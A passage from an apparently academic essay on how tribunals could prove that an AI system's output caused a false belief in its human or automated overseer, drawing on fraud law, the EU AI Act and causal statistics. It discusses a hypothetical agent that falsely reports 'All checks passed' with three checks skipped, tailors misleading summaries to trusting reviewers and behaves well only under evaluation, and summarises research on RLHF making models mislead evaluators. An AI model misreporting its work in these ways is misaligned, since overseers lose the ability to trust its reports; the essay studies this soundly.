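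The case therefore shows why a tribunal should not infer belief from reliance. A drafter could also take from it a test of whether the output influenced the overseer's decision, regardless of what the overseer believed. That test would suit a claim for compensation, where the harm comes from the decision. It would suit a count of deceptive reports less well, because it would include reports that a reviewer saw through but had to act on because procedure required it.

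Zurich's lawyers accepted that someone who *knows* a statement is false cannot sue over it. Lord Clarke was not sure this is always so, because even an insurer certain of a lie might pay if a judge could believe it. In any case, Zurich only suspected fraud and didn't know its extent. Hayward's lies may still have raised its estimate of how badly he was hurt, and a rule based on shifts in credence could count that increase.

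### Presuming reliance

Courts often avoid some of these difficulties with a presumption, which lets them treat something as proved unless the other side shows otherwise. In English law, if a false statement was material and the person who received it then made a contract, a court can usually infer that the statement influenced them. Lord Clarke describes this as an inference of fact and thinks it very difficult to rebut in cases of fraud.

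Part of the reason is that a fraudster chose to lie because the truth might not have worked, so it would be odd to let him argue afterwards that the lie made no difference. This reasoning does not carry over to a belief-induction rule, which applies whether or not the agent chose the false statement for its effect. Only the weaker point that material statements tend to influence their readers still applies.

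American securities law goes further, and presumes reliance even for investors who never read the false statement. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders had sold their stock after Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. They said the denials had kept the share price down. They could not have sued as a group if each had to prove that they personally relied on the denials. The US Supreme Court allowed reliance to be presumed instead. In a developed market, public information affects the price, and most people who trade at that price trust it. A false public statement can therefore reach investors through the price.

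In the US Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc* (2014), often called *Halliburton II*, the Court refused to overrule *Basic*. To use the presumption, investors must show that:

1. the false statement was public;
2. it was material;
3. the stock traded in an efficient market; and
4. they traded after the statement and before the truth came out.

The Court explained that this is two presumptions, that the statement affected the price and that the investor relied on the price. A company can rebut the first by showing that the statement did not move the price, and *Halliburton II* allows it to do so before a court certifies the investors as a class. It can rebut the second by showing, for example, that a particular shareholder thought the denials were false but sold anyway because of political pressure to divest.

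This is consistent with *Hayward*, even though the doubting shareholder loses and the doubting insurer wins, because both courts were asking about causation. The shareholder would have sold whatever the company said, whereas Zurich paid more because of what Hayward said.

Three justices would have overruled *Basic*, partly on the ground that many investors buy a stock because they think its price is wrong. The majority replied that these investors still expect the price to reflect the truth eventually, since they could not profit otherwise. So the presumption is disputed even in securities fraud cases, for which it was designed.

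### Whether oversight has a market price

A shared status display is probably the closest thing in AI oversight to a market price. Suppose the developer's dashboard turns a model's entry green when the agent's summary contains "All checks passed". A director who never reads summaries sees the green entry and signs the release.

The first half of the presumption would be easier to establish here than in a stock market, because an investigator can give the dashboard a corrected summary and see whether the light still turns green. The second half is also plausible, since a director who uses the display presumably trusts it.

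But a share price combines the judgments of many traders, who have a reason to look for the truth because they can lose money if they are wrong. The dashboard repeats one report, and its green light did not reflect the log, even though the log was available inside the company. The presumption also establishes less than a belief-induction rule requires. The director may have concluded from the green light that the model met the release criteria, without knowing that there were 40 checks.

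Another difference is that the second engineer's knowledge of the skipped checks did not change the dashboard. In *Basic*, the US Supreme Court said that a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the "market makers", the dealers who help set the price, already knew the truth, because the price would then have reflected it. The second engineer's knowledge would rebut the presumption only if she had corrected the display or warned the director.

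There is no equivalent of the market price when a reviewer read the summary herself, but there is also less need for one, since a tribunal can question one reviewer but not millions of anonymous traders. A modest presumption would still be useful. If the reviewer opened a false and material report and then approved the release, the tribunal could presume that she believed the report. Evidence that she knew the truth, doubted the report, or routinely approved everything should be enough to rebut that presumption.

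### Surveys with a control group

The Lanham Act, a US federal statute, lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising. *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys* explains that courts assume a literally false claim deceived consumers. If the claim is literally true but conveys something false, the result depends on how a significant number of consumers understood it. Klass finds that the Act's rules mix all three of his approaches to deception. The assumption about literal falsehoods looks interpretive, while evidence about what consumers understood belongs to the causal-predictive approach.

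The agent's summary, "All checks passed," is literally false if "all" plainly means the 40 checks on the list, and a tribunal that followed these rules would then need no evidence from readers. If "all" could also mean the 37 that ran, the tribunal would want a survey of readers.

Such surveys need a control group because people give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the advertisement. Some guess, some tend to say yes, and some give the answer they think the interviewer wants. The researchers show one group the disputed advertisement and another group a similar but harmless version, then subtract the second group's rate of false impressions from the first group's. According to *Surveying the Truth* (2016), a slide deck by the consultancy Analysis Group, a "significant" share generally means about 20% of consumers after this subtraction. That is a rule of thumb, so a tribunal should not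 treat 19% as proof that an advertisement is harmless.

Courts can also disregard a survey for reasons other than its percentage. Pernod sued its rival Bacardi over a rum sold in the United States with a label that included the words "Havana Club brand Puerto Rican Rum". Pernod's survey purported to show that the words "Havana Club" made 18% of consumers think the rum came from Cuba or had Cuban ingredients, according to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*. But Bacardi won because the label as a whole accurately stated where the rum was made. Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012) reports that only one earlier federal appeals decision had supported such a defence against surveys, and that other courts had not followed it.

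An agent's developer might cite the case to argue that the attached log corrects the summary, as "Puerto Rican" corrected "Havana". The argument would be much stronger if the summary itself had listed the skipped checks, because a shopper can read the whole label in a few seconds, while the log takes 20 minutes to read.

### An early measurement of evaluators' errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison of this kind on people checking AI outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding outputs that people are likely to approve. The researchers tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect, even when nobody intends this.

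The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide between two possible answers. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the code.

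The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They rated their confidence that each output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted ratings above 50% as approval. For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbots.

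The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. The researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
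| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained model's incorrect programs were often less readable, but they still passed every test the evaluator thought to run.

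The "before" column shows that evaluators approved more than 40% of the wrong answers about passages even before RLHF, so a study that measured only the trained model would have greatly overstated the effect of training.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. In their own study it did little better than chance, so it could not replace evidence from the people who read the model's output.

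A tribunal could not take a rate from these results and apply it to the reviewer, because the two base models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small and the evaluators were not professional overseers with a log to consult. But the same design would work well here, because it compares outputs under the same time limit and records each reader's belief before they learn the answer.

### Eighty reviewers and two summaries

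Suppose the tribunal commissions its own experiment. An independent researcher recruits 80 reviewers who do the same job at similar companies and randomly assigns them to two groups of 40. Everyone has eight minutes and the same log. The first group sees "All checks passed", and 22 of its members come to believe that all 40 checks ran and passed. The second group sees "Thirty-seven checks passed and three were skipped", followed by the names of the skipped checks. Six reviewers in this group still form the false belief, perhaps because they skimmed.

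The rates are 55% and 15%, a difference of 40 percentage points. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.097.

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 to 59 points. The lower end is just above the 20% used in advertising surveys. With 20 reviewers in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 13 to 67 points, so the result would be less convincing.

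The 40 points measure the difference between a false summary and a candid one, and a different control could give a different result. Suppose a third group received the log with no summary, and 40% of them assumed that everything had passed. The false summary would then have raised that share by only 15 points. A tribunal that wants to know whether the agent's wording misled people should use the candid summary as the control, but it should also ask for the third group if the developer claims that reviewers always assume success.

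This is good evidence of a tendency but much weaker evidence about the reviewer in the case. Of the 40 people who saw what she saw, 55% formed the false belief, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 70%. On its own, this result does not establish that she probably formed the belief.

The tribunal can do better by comparing her with the participants who, like her, never opened the log. Suppose 23 people in the first group didn't open it, and 20 of them formed the false belief. The relevant rate is then 87%, although with so few people the interval is still wide, from about 68% to 95%. Her note and the cancelled server would strengthen the inference, but a message to the second engineer asking about "the three we're missing" would defeat it.

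Participants may also be more careful than usual because they know someone is studying them, or less careful because no real release depends on their answer. The researcher can reduce the first problem by mixing the disputed report with ordinary ones without revealing which one matters. The second is harder to avoid, though the researcher could pay participants for correct decisions, as Wen and colleagues did.

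The experiment also bears on whether the summary caused the belief, through the probability of necessity, but that calculation needs further assumptions.

### Replaying the monitor

An investigator can restore an automated monitor to its earlier state and run it as often as necessary, which is impossible with a person. The reviewer cannot forget what she has learned and read the summary again, and Wen and colleagues had to make sure that no evaluator saw the same question twice.

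On the behavioural definition, the monitor believed the report only if learning the truth would have changed what it did. To test this, the investigator runs the monitor on the saved report, then on the same report with an added sentence plainly stating that three checks did not run. Many AI models give varying answers to the same input, so each version needs repeated runs. The investigator should also run a control, because adding any sentence might change the result.

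| Input | Runs that pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The original report | 49 |
| With "Three checks did not run" added | 4 |
| With "Three checks ran on the backup server" added | 48 |

These invented results would be strong evidence that the monitor had the false belief. If it had passed the second version 47 times, it would probably have had no belief about the checks.

One pair of sentences might be unusual, so the investigator should also try other wordings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest random sampling for problems too large to check exhaustively. An investigator could likewise sample from many reports with skipped checks, though the saved report is still the best evidence of what happened in this case.

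Replaying a monitor's decision requires everything that affected it: the exact version of the model, its instructions, the full input, any files it retrieved, and settings such as how much randomness it used. If the monitor relies on another company's model, that company may since have changed or withdrawn it. A developer should therefore save the inputs and ask its supplier to keep old versions available for as long as a dispute could arise.

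### Who holds the evidence

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered whether Albania was responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. Britain could hardly obtain direct proof of what Albania knew because Albania controlled the territory, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference.

That reasoning helps an accuser when the accused controls the evidence, but here the accuser often controls it. If a developer bought the agent from a supplier and accuses it of deceiving a reviewer, the developer employs the reviewer and keeps the access records, the approval notes and the monitor's inputs. The supplier has none of these. It would be unfair to let the developer prove its own belief by inference when it could have kept better records. If the developer deleted records without a good reason, the tribunal should be more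 willing to conclude that they would not have supported its case.

The supplier may still control other evidence, such as how it trained the agent and what the agent wrote for other customers. Where it does, the developer should be allowed to rely more freely on inference.

The positions change again if a regulator brings the case and the developer built the agent itself. The developer then holds the evidence about both the agent and the reviewer, and may want to deny that the reviewer was deceived. The *Corfu Channel* reasoning applies fully here. A clause should therefore assign the burden of proof according to who could have kept each record, instead of always favouring the accuser or the accused.

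### Recording credence before and after reading

The most useful record would be of how likely the reviewer thinks it is that all 40 checks ran and passed, both before she opens the report and after she finishes reading it. She could enter each estimate in a form that timestamps and locks it.

Suppose she enters 0.60 before reading the report and 0.97 after. The second number shows that she held the belief, and strongly enough to approve the release if she needed a credence above 0.95 to do so. The first shows that she did not already hold it that strongly. Tarsney's definition requires both numbers and a third, her credence if fully informed. If she had entered 0.97 both times, the tribunal would know that she held the false belief but would have little reason to think that she formed it by reading the report.

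Reviewers might not answer honestly. A cautious one could enter 0.5 every time to avoid blame. Paying for accuracy can help, but only if the payment formula rewards honest answers. Wen and colleagues warn against treating their evaluators' answers as true probabilities, because their payments deliberately discouraged people from choosing 50%. In the programming task, an evaluator who claimed full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2. Someone who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct would therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and only $3.20 from claiming 75% confidence.

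A proper scoring rule avoids this by paying people the most, on average, when they state their actual credence. One such rule pays $10 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the gap between the stated credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The same evaluator would expect $7.60 from answering 0.6 and $6.00 from claiming certainty. To use this rule, the developer would have to check at least some reports against their logs to know the right answers.

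Asking the question can also change what the reviewer does. Someone who has just estimated the chance that all 40 checks ran is more likely to open the log. That is good for safety, but it makes her answers weaker evidence about reviewers who weren't asked. The developer could put the question among several others and ask it on a random tenth of reports. At 30 seconds a report, a reviewer who handles 60 reports a day would spend about three minutes a day on it. For releases where a mistake would be serious, the developer could ask every time.

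## Tracing the false belief to the AI's output

A belief-induction rule applies only if the AI's output produced the false belief, but the existing texts use words like "induce" and "cause" without defining them. A drafter can choose from several tests of causation, which give different results mainly when the belief had more than one source.

### Four tests and three reviewers

The simplest test is but-for cause. The summary caused the reviewer's belief if she would not have held it without the summary.

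A looser test requires only that the statement was one cause among several. The leading English case is *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), which the Privy Council's *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd (Appellant) v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025) discusses. The Reverend Edgington lent money to a company whose prospectus said it would use the money to develop its business. The directors meant to pay off pressing debts instead. Edgington also believed, through his own mistake, that he would have a charge over the company's property, and he admitted that he would not have lent the money otherwise. The Court of Appeal still held the directors liable, because their misstatement had also influenced him and did not have to be the only cause.

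The court was explaining why Edgington lent the money, not why he believed the prospectus. The Privy Council calls the first link "reliance in action" and the second "reliance in belief". A belief-induction rule concerns the second link, from output to belief, but a drafter can apply the same test there.

Some American courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have destroyed the house alone, so neither is a but-for cause, but both are substantial factors. The test is weak because no one has defined how much counts as substantial.

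The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more exact account that handles cases with two sufficient causes by varying the background facts. Suppose the test scheduler also sends the reviewer a message that all 40 checks passed, and either the summary or this message alone would have convinced her. Let *S* be 1 if the summary contains the claim, *T* be 1 if the scheduler's message contains it, and *B* be 1 if she believes it. Then *B* = max(*S*, *T*). While *T* is 1, changing *S* to 0 makes no difference to *B*. If the investigator sets *T* to 0, the same change takes *B* from 1 to 0, so the summary counts as a cause. The scheduler's message counts for the same reason. In a later version of the account, the summary and the message together are the cause and each is part of it, so a clause that adopts this version should read "caused or helped to cause".

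The table applies the tests to three reviewers. The first already believed a colleague's claim that all 40 checks had passed, and the summary repeated it. The second received the summary and the scheduler's message at the same time. The third had also believed a colleague, but the agent reported to her only how long the tests took.

| Test | Already convinced | Misled by two reports at once | Existing error left uncorrected |
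|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Not a cause, unless she would otherwise have found out | Neither report is a cause | A cause only if the comparison is a candid report |
| One cause among several | A cause only if it strengthened or sustained the belief | Both are causes | Not a cause |
| Substantial factor | Probably not a cause | Both are causes | Probably not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl | Depends on how the investigator models her belief | Both are causes, or parts of one | A cause only if the model includes a candid report as an alternative |

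The middle column is a good reason not to rely on the but-for test alone. If a developer's agents always filed false reports in pairs, none of them would ever count as deceptive under that test.

The Halpern–Pearl account has a different problem with the reviewer who was already convinced, because its verdict depends on how the investigator models the case. If the investigator writes *B* = max(colleague, summary), the reviewer's case has the same structure as that of the reviewer with two reports, and the summary counts as a cause even though it changed nothing. If the model also records that a summary can form a belief only in someone who does not yet have it, the summary is not a cause. The account doesn't determine which model is right, but the investigator can use the reviewer's timestamped credences to decide. If her credence was 0.97 before and after the summary, the second model fits.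 If the summary raised her credence from 0.80 to 0.97, and she needed more than 0.95 to approve the release, the summary is a but-for cause of a belief strong enough to act on.

### Causing an error and leaving it alone

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguish causing a false belief from allowing it to continue. Causing someone to *keep* a belief falls between the two. Suppose the reviewer already believed her colleague's claim and had planned to check it against the log, but dropped the plan when she read the summary. The summary caused her to keep a false belief she would otherwise have lost. The report about how long the tests took only allowed her false belief to continue.

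Chisholm and Feehan were defining intentional deception, and the intent requirement makes it reasonable to include some silences. Without that requirement, any output that failed to correct a reader's mistake could count as deceptive, even if the system could not have known about the mistake. A clause should therefore cover outputs that cause an overseer to form or keep a false belief, and cover silence only where the system had a duty to report the fact.

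English law draws a similar line. According to the Privy Council, people are liable for causing a false belief, but generally not for failing to correct one that somebody holds independently. Insurance contracts are an exception because the parties must disclose material facts. Hiding a fact also counts as causing a false belief. In *Gordon v Selico* (1986), the seller of a flat covered up dry rot, and the buyer won even though he had not known of the cover-up. An agent that moved its record of skipped checks to a folder reviewers never open would be in a similar position to the seller, even if its summary made no claim about the number of checks.

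A belief that was true when the person formed it is harder to classify. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ray* (1974), a man ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, changed his mind after eating, and ran when the waiter left the room. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that his conduct was a continuing representation that he meant to pay, so he had deceived the waiter. The FAA's training group was in a similar position when Boeing widened the range of MCAS without telling it. If an agent reports at noon that it will run all 40 checks overnight, and its reviewers expect to hear about any change, the noon message should count as a cause of what they believe the next morning. But the judges were divided even in a case as simple as Ray, so a clause should say which reports an agent has to keep up to date.

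### Beliefs nobody thinks about

A reviewer forms many beliefs from a report without putting them into words. When she reads "All checks passed", she takes for granted that the agent tested the version of the model that the company is about to release. *Ivanishvili* concerned this kind of assumption.

Bidzina Ivanishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, was a client of Credit Suisse. In 2011 and 2012, he moved over $750 million into two life insurance policies issued by the bank's subsidiary in Bermuda. Patrice Lescaudron, the Credit Suisse banker who recommended the policies, was defrauding him and was later convicted in Switzerland. Bermuda's Chief Justice found that Lescaudron, by recommending the policies, had implied that he was not managing the family's accounts fraudulently and did not intend to. The Court of Appeal rejected this part of the claim because Ivanishvili had not shown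 that he was aware of any such assurance, or even testified that he assumed it.

Some English judges had taken the same view. In *Leeds City Council v Barclays* (2021), councils that had borrowed from Barclays said the bank had implied that the benchmark interest rates in their loans were set honestly. The High Court struck out the claims because the councils did not allege that they had been aware of this implied statement when they borrowed. *Deceit in the UKPC* (Hoyle, 2025) describes "a battle raging in English law" over the point.

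The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, rejected the requirement in November 2025. Lord Leggatt compared two cab drivers, each hailed by someone who plans to run off without paying. One driver stops without thinking, while the other consciously reasons that hailing a cab implies an intention to pay. Both are victims of deceit, and Lord Leggatt thought that a rule protecting only the second would be "a charter for fraudsters".

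Responsibility depends instead on where the assumption came from. The defendant is responsible for an assumption if what the defendant said or did would normally lead someone in the claimant's position to make it, but not if the claimant reached it independently. On this test, the agent's summary caused the reviewer's assumption about the version of the model. If she also assumed that the company's lawyers had approved the release, because they usually finish first, the summary did not cause that assumption, even if it occurred to her while she was reading.

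The judgment also helps with automated monitors. Lord Leggatt cites an English decision holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine if the machine would have processed the correct information differently. This is close to the second condition in Ward and colleagues' definition of belief. But English law does not require the machine to believe anything. The claimant is the person relying on the machine, who assumes that the information it received was true. A drafter who is uncomfortable attributing beliefs to programs could likewise treat the false belief as the developer's.

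Borrowing the test calls for caution. Deceit requires a speaker who intends the statement to be believed and does not believe it to be true, so a court can relax the rules on awareness without holding honest people liable. A belief-induction rule has no such protection, so it must rely more on the requirement that the assumption be a natural response to the output. The clause itself should state that requirement.

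The ruling's status in England is also less certain than its language suggests. Privy Council decisions do not ordinarily bind English courts, although the parties argued this case on the basis that Bermudian and English law were the same, and the Privy Council stated its conclusion for both. 39 Essex Chambers' *Privy Council Judgment in Credit Suisse Life Ltd v Ivanishvili* (2025) describes the decision as changing the law on fraudulent misrepresentation, and HFW's *The Commercial Litigation Case Update* (2026) includes it among the cases for English commercial litigators to know. Anyone relying on it in England would still need to check how the High Court has since treated it. Ivanishvili's misrepresentation claim still failed despite the ruling on awareness, because he had brought it too late under Georgian law. He and his family kept only their damages for breach of contract and fiduciary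 duty.

### What a reasonable official would have done

Tribunals may also need to know whether the truth would have changed the overseer's decision, and she may not be a reliable witness about that. In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a hypothetical official would have decided, rather than the actual one.

Divna Maslenjak, an ethnic Serb from Bosnia, obtained refugee status in the United States after telling officials that her husband had evaded service in the Bosnian Serb army. He had actually been an officer in a brigade that took part in the Srebrenica massacre. When she applied for citizenship, she swore that she had never lied to immigration officials. She became a citizen in 2007, and prosecutors later charged her with obtaining citizenship illegally. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict her even if her false statements had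 not influenced the decision to grant her citizenship.

The Supreme Court held that this was wrong, because a lie must have played some role in the award of citizenship. A jury has to consider how the truth would have affected a reasonable official who applied the law properly. The government can succeed by showing either that the truth would itself have disqualified the applicant, or that it would have led reasonable officials to investigate and the investigation "would predictably have disclosed" a disqualifying fact. Klass summarises the decision as requiring the lie to lead directly to citizenship, which leaves little room for the second route. The applicant has a complete defence if she was qualified all along.

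The Court did not require proof of exactly what an investigation would have found, because the person who lied had obstructed it and should bear the uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose agent reported falsely and whose records of the test run have since disappeared.

If the developer's policy requires all 40 checks, the three skipped ones are enough to disqualify the model. If the policy lets a reviewer approve a model after looking into any gaps, the tribunal should ask whether a reasonable reviewer would have run the missing checks and whether one of them would predictably have failed. If someone runs them now and they all pass, the equivalent of Maslenjak's defence applies, and the company has no reason to withdraw the model on this ground. But the reviewer was still misled, and the agent may write the same summary next time, when a skipped check would have failed.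 The defence should therefore limit the power to undo an approval but not prevent a finding of deception.

Asking what a hypothetical official would have done works well in citizenship cases because the law leaves officials little discretion. But two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether three missing checks matter. Where policy leaves that choice to the reviewer, her past decisions are better evidence of what she would have done.

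Justice Alito agreed with the result but would have required only that the lie had a "natural tendency to influence" the outcome. In one of his examples, eight co-workers draw names for football tickets, and the winner had put his name in twice. He broke the rules to get the tickets, even though he might have won with one slip. This tendency test spares a tribunal from working out what would have been decided without the lie, which can be difficult. When the case went back to the appeals court, the government could not show that a properly instructed jury would have convicted Maslenjak, according to Justia's *United States v. Maslenjak* (2019).

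### The EU's ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of some AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. On its face, this second requirement is a but-for test of the person's decision rather than their belief.

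The European Commission reads the article more loosely in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It requires a "plausible/reasonably likely causal link" between the technique and its effect on behaviour. Borrowing from consumer law, it adds that the effect need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that it is likely. This makes the article much closer to a tendency test than its wording suggests. The Court of Justice might disagree. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court has the final word.

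In one of the Commission's examples, a system learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it once the evaluation is over. The article may prohibit this if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if no human intended it. The Commission does not explain how the harm would occur, but presumably the evaluator comes to think the system is safe, someone therefore releases it, and other people suffer the harm.

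The Commission also excludes harm from external factors that the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. Its example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life. A colleague's false remark to the reviewer could be such a factor. The remark would be harder to exclude if the developer knew that staff often announced test results before the reports arrived.

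The ban might not apply to the forty checks. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, which probably covers an agent that the developer built for its own tests. If the developer bought the agent from a supplier, it may already have been on the market, but the ban would still require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The article also protects only people, so misleading a monitor is not enough by itself.

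### From two percentages to a probability

In the experiment with 80 reviewers, 55% of those who saw the false summary formed the false belief, compared with 15% of those who saw a candid one. A tribunal can use these figures to estimate the probability of necessity, the chance that someone who saw the summary and formed the belief would not have formed it otherwise. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that, if a researcher assigned the summaries at random, this chance is at least

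(0.55 − 0.15) / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

To see why this is a minimum, imagine that 100 reviewers see the false summary and 55 believe it. Because the assignment was random, about 15 of the 100 would have formed the false belief even after the candid summary. Nobody can tell which 15, since no reviewer can read both summaries for the first time. If all 15 are among the 55, the other 40 believers would have learned the truth from the candid summary, and the probability is 40/55, or about 0.73. If none of the 15 are among the 55, all 55 would have learned the truth, and the probability is 1. From the experiment, we can conclude only that the probability is between about 0.73 and 1.

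The probability equals the minimum if everyone misled by the candid summary would also have been misled by the false one. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity, and it is plausible here but not certain. A suspicious reviewer might open the log whenever she sees the word "all", but trust a detailed sentence, skim it and miss the skips. If five reviewers in 100 were like this, only ten of the 55 believers would have been misled either way, and the probability would be 45/55, or about 0.82.

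Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when exposure more than doubles the risk of an injury. They show that if the exposure was as good as random, more than doubling the risk means the probability of necessity must be above one half. The false summary multiplied the rate of false belief by about 3.7, well above the required doubling.

The 0.73 is uncertain, however, because each group had only 40 reviewers. By a standard approximation, its 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, so the experiment does not rule out a minimum below one half. With 80 reviewers in each group and the same rates, the interval would start at about 0.52. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the more general point that even the best possible group data usually leave a range for the probability of causation in a single case, and that a limited sample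 widens that range.

The calculation also treats belief as all or nothing. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to ordered outcomes, so a researcher could use reviewers' credences on a five-point scale. In either form, the probability of necessity is a but-for measure, so it would be close to zero for a reviewer who also had the scheduler's message, and a tribunal would need one of the other tests.

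### Whether the figure applies to this reviewer

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) states two assumptions behind applying group figures to one person. In its example, Juanita took a drug and then developed diabetes. She must be similar enough to the people in the study for their probabilities to apply to her, and her taking the drug must not be evidence of how she would respond to it.

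The reviewer meets the first condition if her training, time, access and experience of this agent were about the same as the participants'. If she had caught the agent hiding skipped checks last month and they had not, the 0.73 does not apply to her.

The researcher should match participants to her on facts settled before anyone saw a report, such as their experience and how often they had opened logs in the past. The fact that she never opened the log was useful evidence of what she believed, but comparing her only with others who never opened it is a poor way to establish the cause. The wording of a summary affects who opens the log, so the people who left it closed after a candid summary may differ from those who left it closed after a false one.

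An agent that adapts to its readers can break the second condition. Suppose that, whenever it skips checks, it sends false summaries to the more trusting half of a company's reviewers and candid ones to the careful half. Eighty per cent of the trusting reviewers form the false belief, and 5% of the careful ones do. Comparing those rates gives (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.80, or about 0.94. This estimate is too high, because trusting reviewers would also be more likely to miss the skipped checks in a candid summary.

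Tian and Pearl correct for this by combining records from ordinary work with an experiment. Across the whole company, 42.5% of reviewers hold the false belief. If the experiment applies to them, 15% would hold it if everyone had received a candid summary. Forty per cent of all reviewers saw a false summary and believed it. Assuming monotonicity, the probability of necessity for those reviewers is

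(0.425 − 0.15) / 0.40 ≈ 0.69.

An automated monitor is easier to test than a human overseer, because the investigator can run the same program again instead of testing similar people. The monitor passed the original report in 49 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 50 when the investigator added that three checks had not run. The same formula gives a minimum probability of (49 − 4) / 49, or about 0.92. If the developer saved the random settings from the original run, the investigator can repeat that run with the corrected input and may not need the probability.

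### Silence as the comparison

All the figures for the reviewer depend on what she would have seen otherwise. The agent could have written a candid summary or no summary at all. In the group that received the log without a summary, 40% assumed that everything had passed.

| What she would have seen instead | Rate of false belief | Minimum probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A candid summary | 15% | 0.73 |
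| The log with no summary | 40% | 0.27 |

If monotonicity holds for both comparisons, these minimums are exact. The false summary then probably caused her belief when compared with a candid summary, but probably did not when compared with no summary. The second result is much less certain. If the group without a summary had 40 members, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from about −7 to 37 points, so the experiment could not establish that the false summary was worse than none.

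The same numbers show how much of the error the agent caused and how much it left uncorrected. Suppose that anyone misled by the candid summary would also be misled by silence, and that anyone misled by silence would also be misled by the false summary. Of the 55 in every 100 reviewers who held the false belief, 15 would have been wrong whatever the agent wrote. Another 25 would have assumed success if it had written nothing, and only the candid summary would have corrected them. The remaining 15 were wrong only because of the false summary.

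A developer could object that a comparison with the candid summary blames its agent for the 25 who would have made the mistake by themselves. This objection holds if the agent had no duty to mention the checks, and in that case the clause should use silence as the baseline. But this agent's task was to report the results, and the reviewer was entitled to a report that named the skipped checks. Silence would also have been a failure, so it is a poor baseline here. A clause should compare the output with the one the agent was supposed to produce.

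## When the overseer misread the output

Suppose the agent's summary instead reads "All completed checks passed". This is true, because 37 of the 40 checks completed and all 37 passed. The reviewer takes it to mean that all 40 passed, and she approves the release. A candid report would have prevented her false belief, so by that comparison the summary caused it. But she could also have avoided the mistake by thinking more about the word "completed".

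Whether her belief should count depends on how she went wrong. There are at least four possibilities:

1. The output is clear and she misreads it. The summary reads "37 of 40 checks passed and 3 did not run", and she takes in only "passed".
2. The output is ambiguous, like the original "All checks passed".
3. The output is true but implies something false. The agent writes "The final check passed", which suggests that it ran the earlier ones too.
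4. The output is technical and she lacks the training to read it. The agent reports that the test program "exited with code 0". Engineers know that this can mean only that no check failed, even if some never ran. A company director might think that everything passed.

"All completed checks passed" is closest to the true output with a false implication, but the word "completed" is a hint. People usually add it for a reason, most likely that some checks did not complete. An attentive reader might notice this, but someone in a hurry would treat the word as padding.

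### The Swiss bank account

American perjury law offers little protection to a listener in the reviewer's position. In 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, whose film company was in bankruptcy proceedings, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was also true, but Bronston had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

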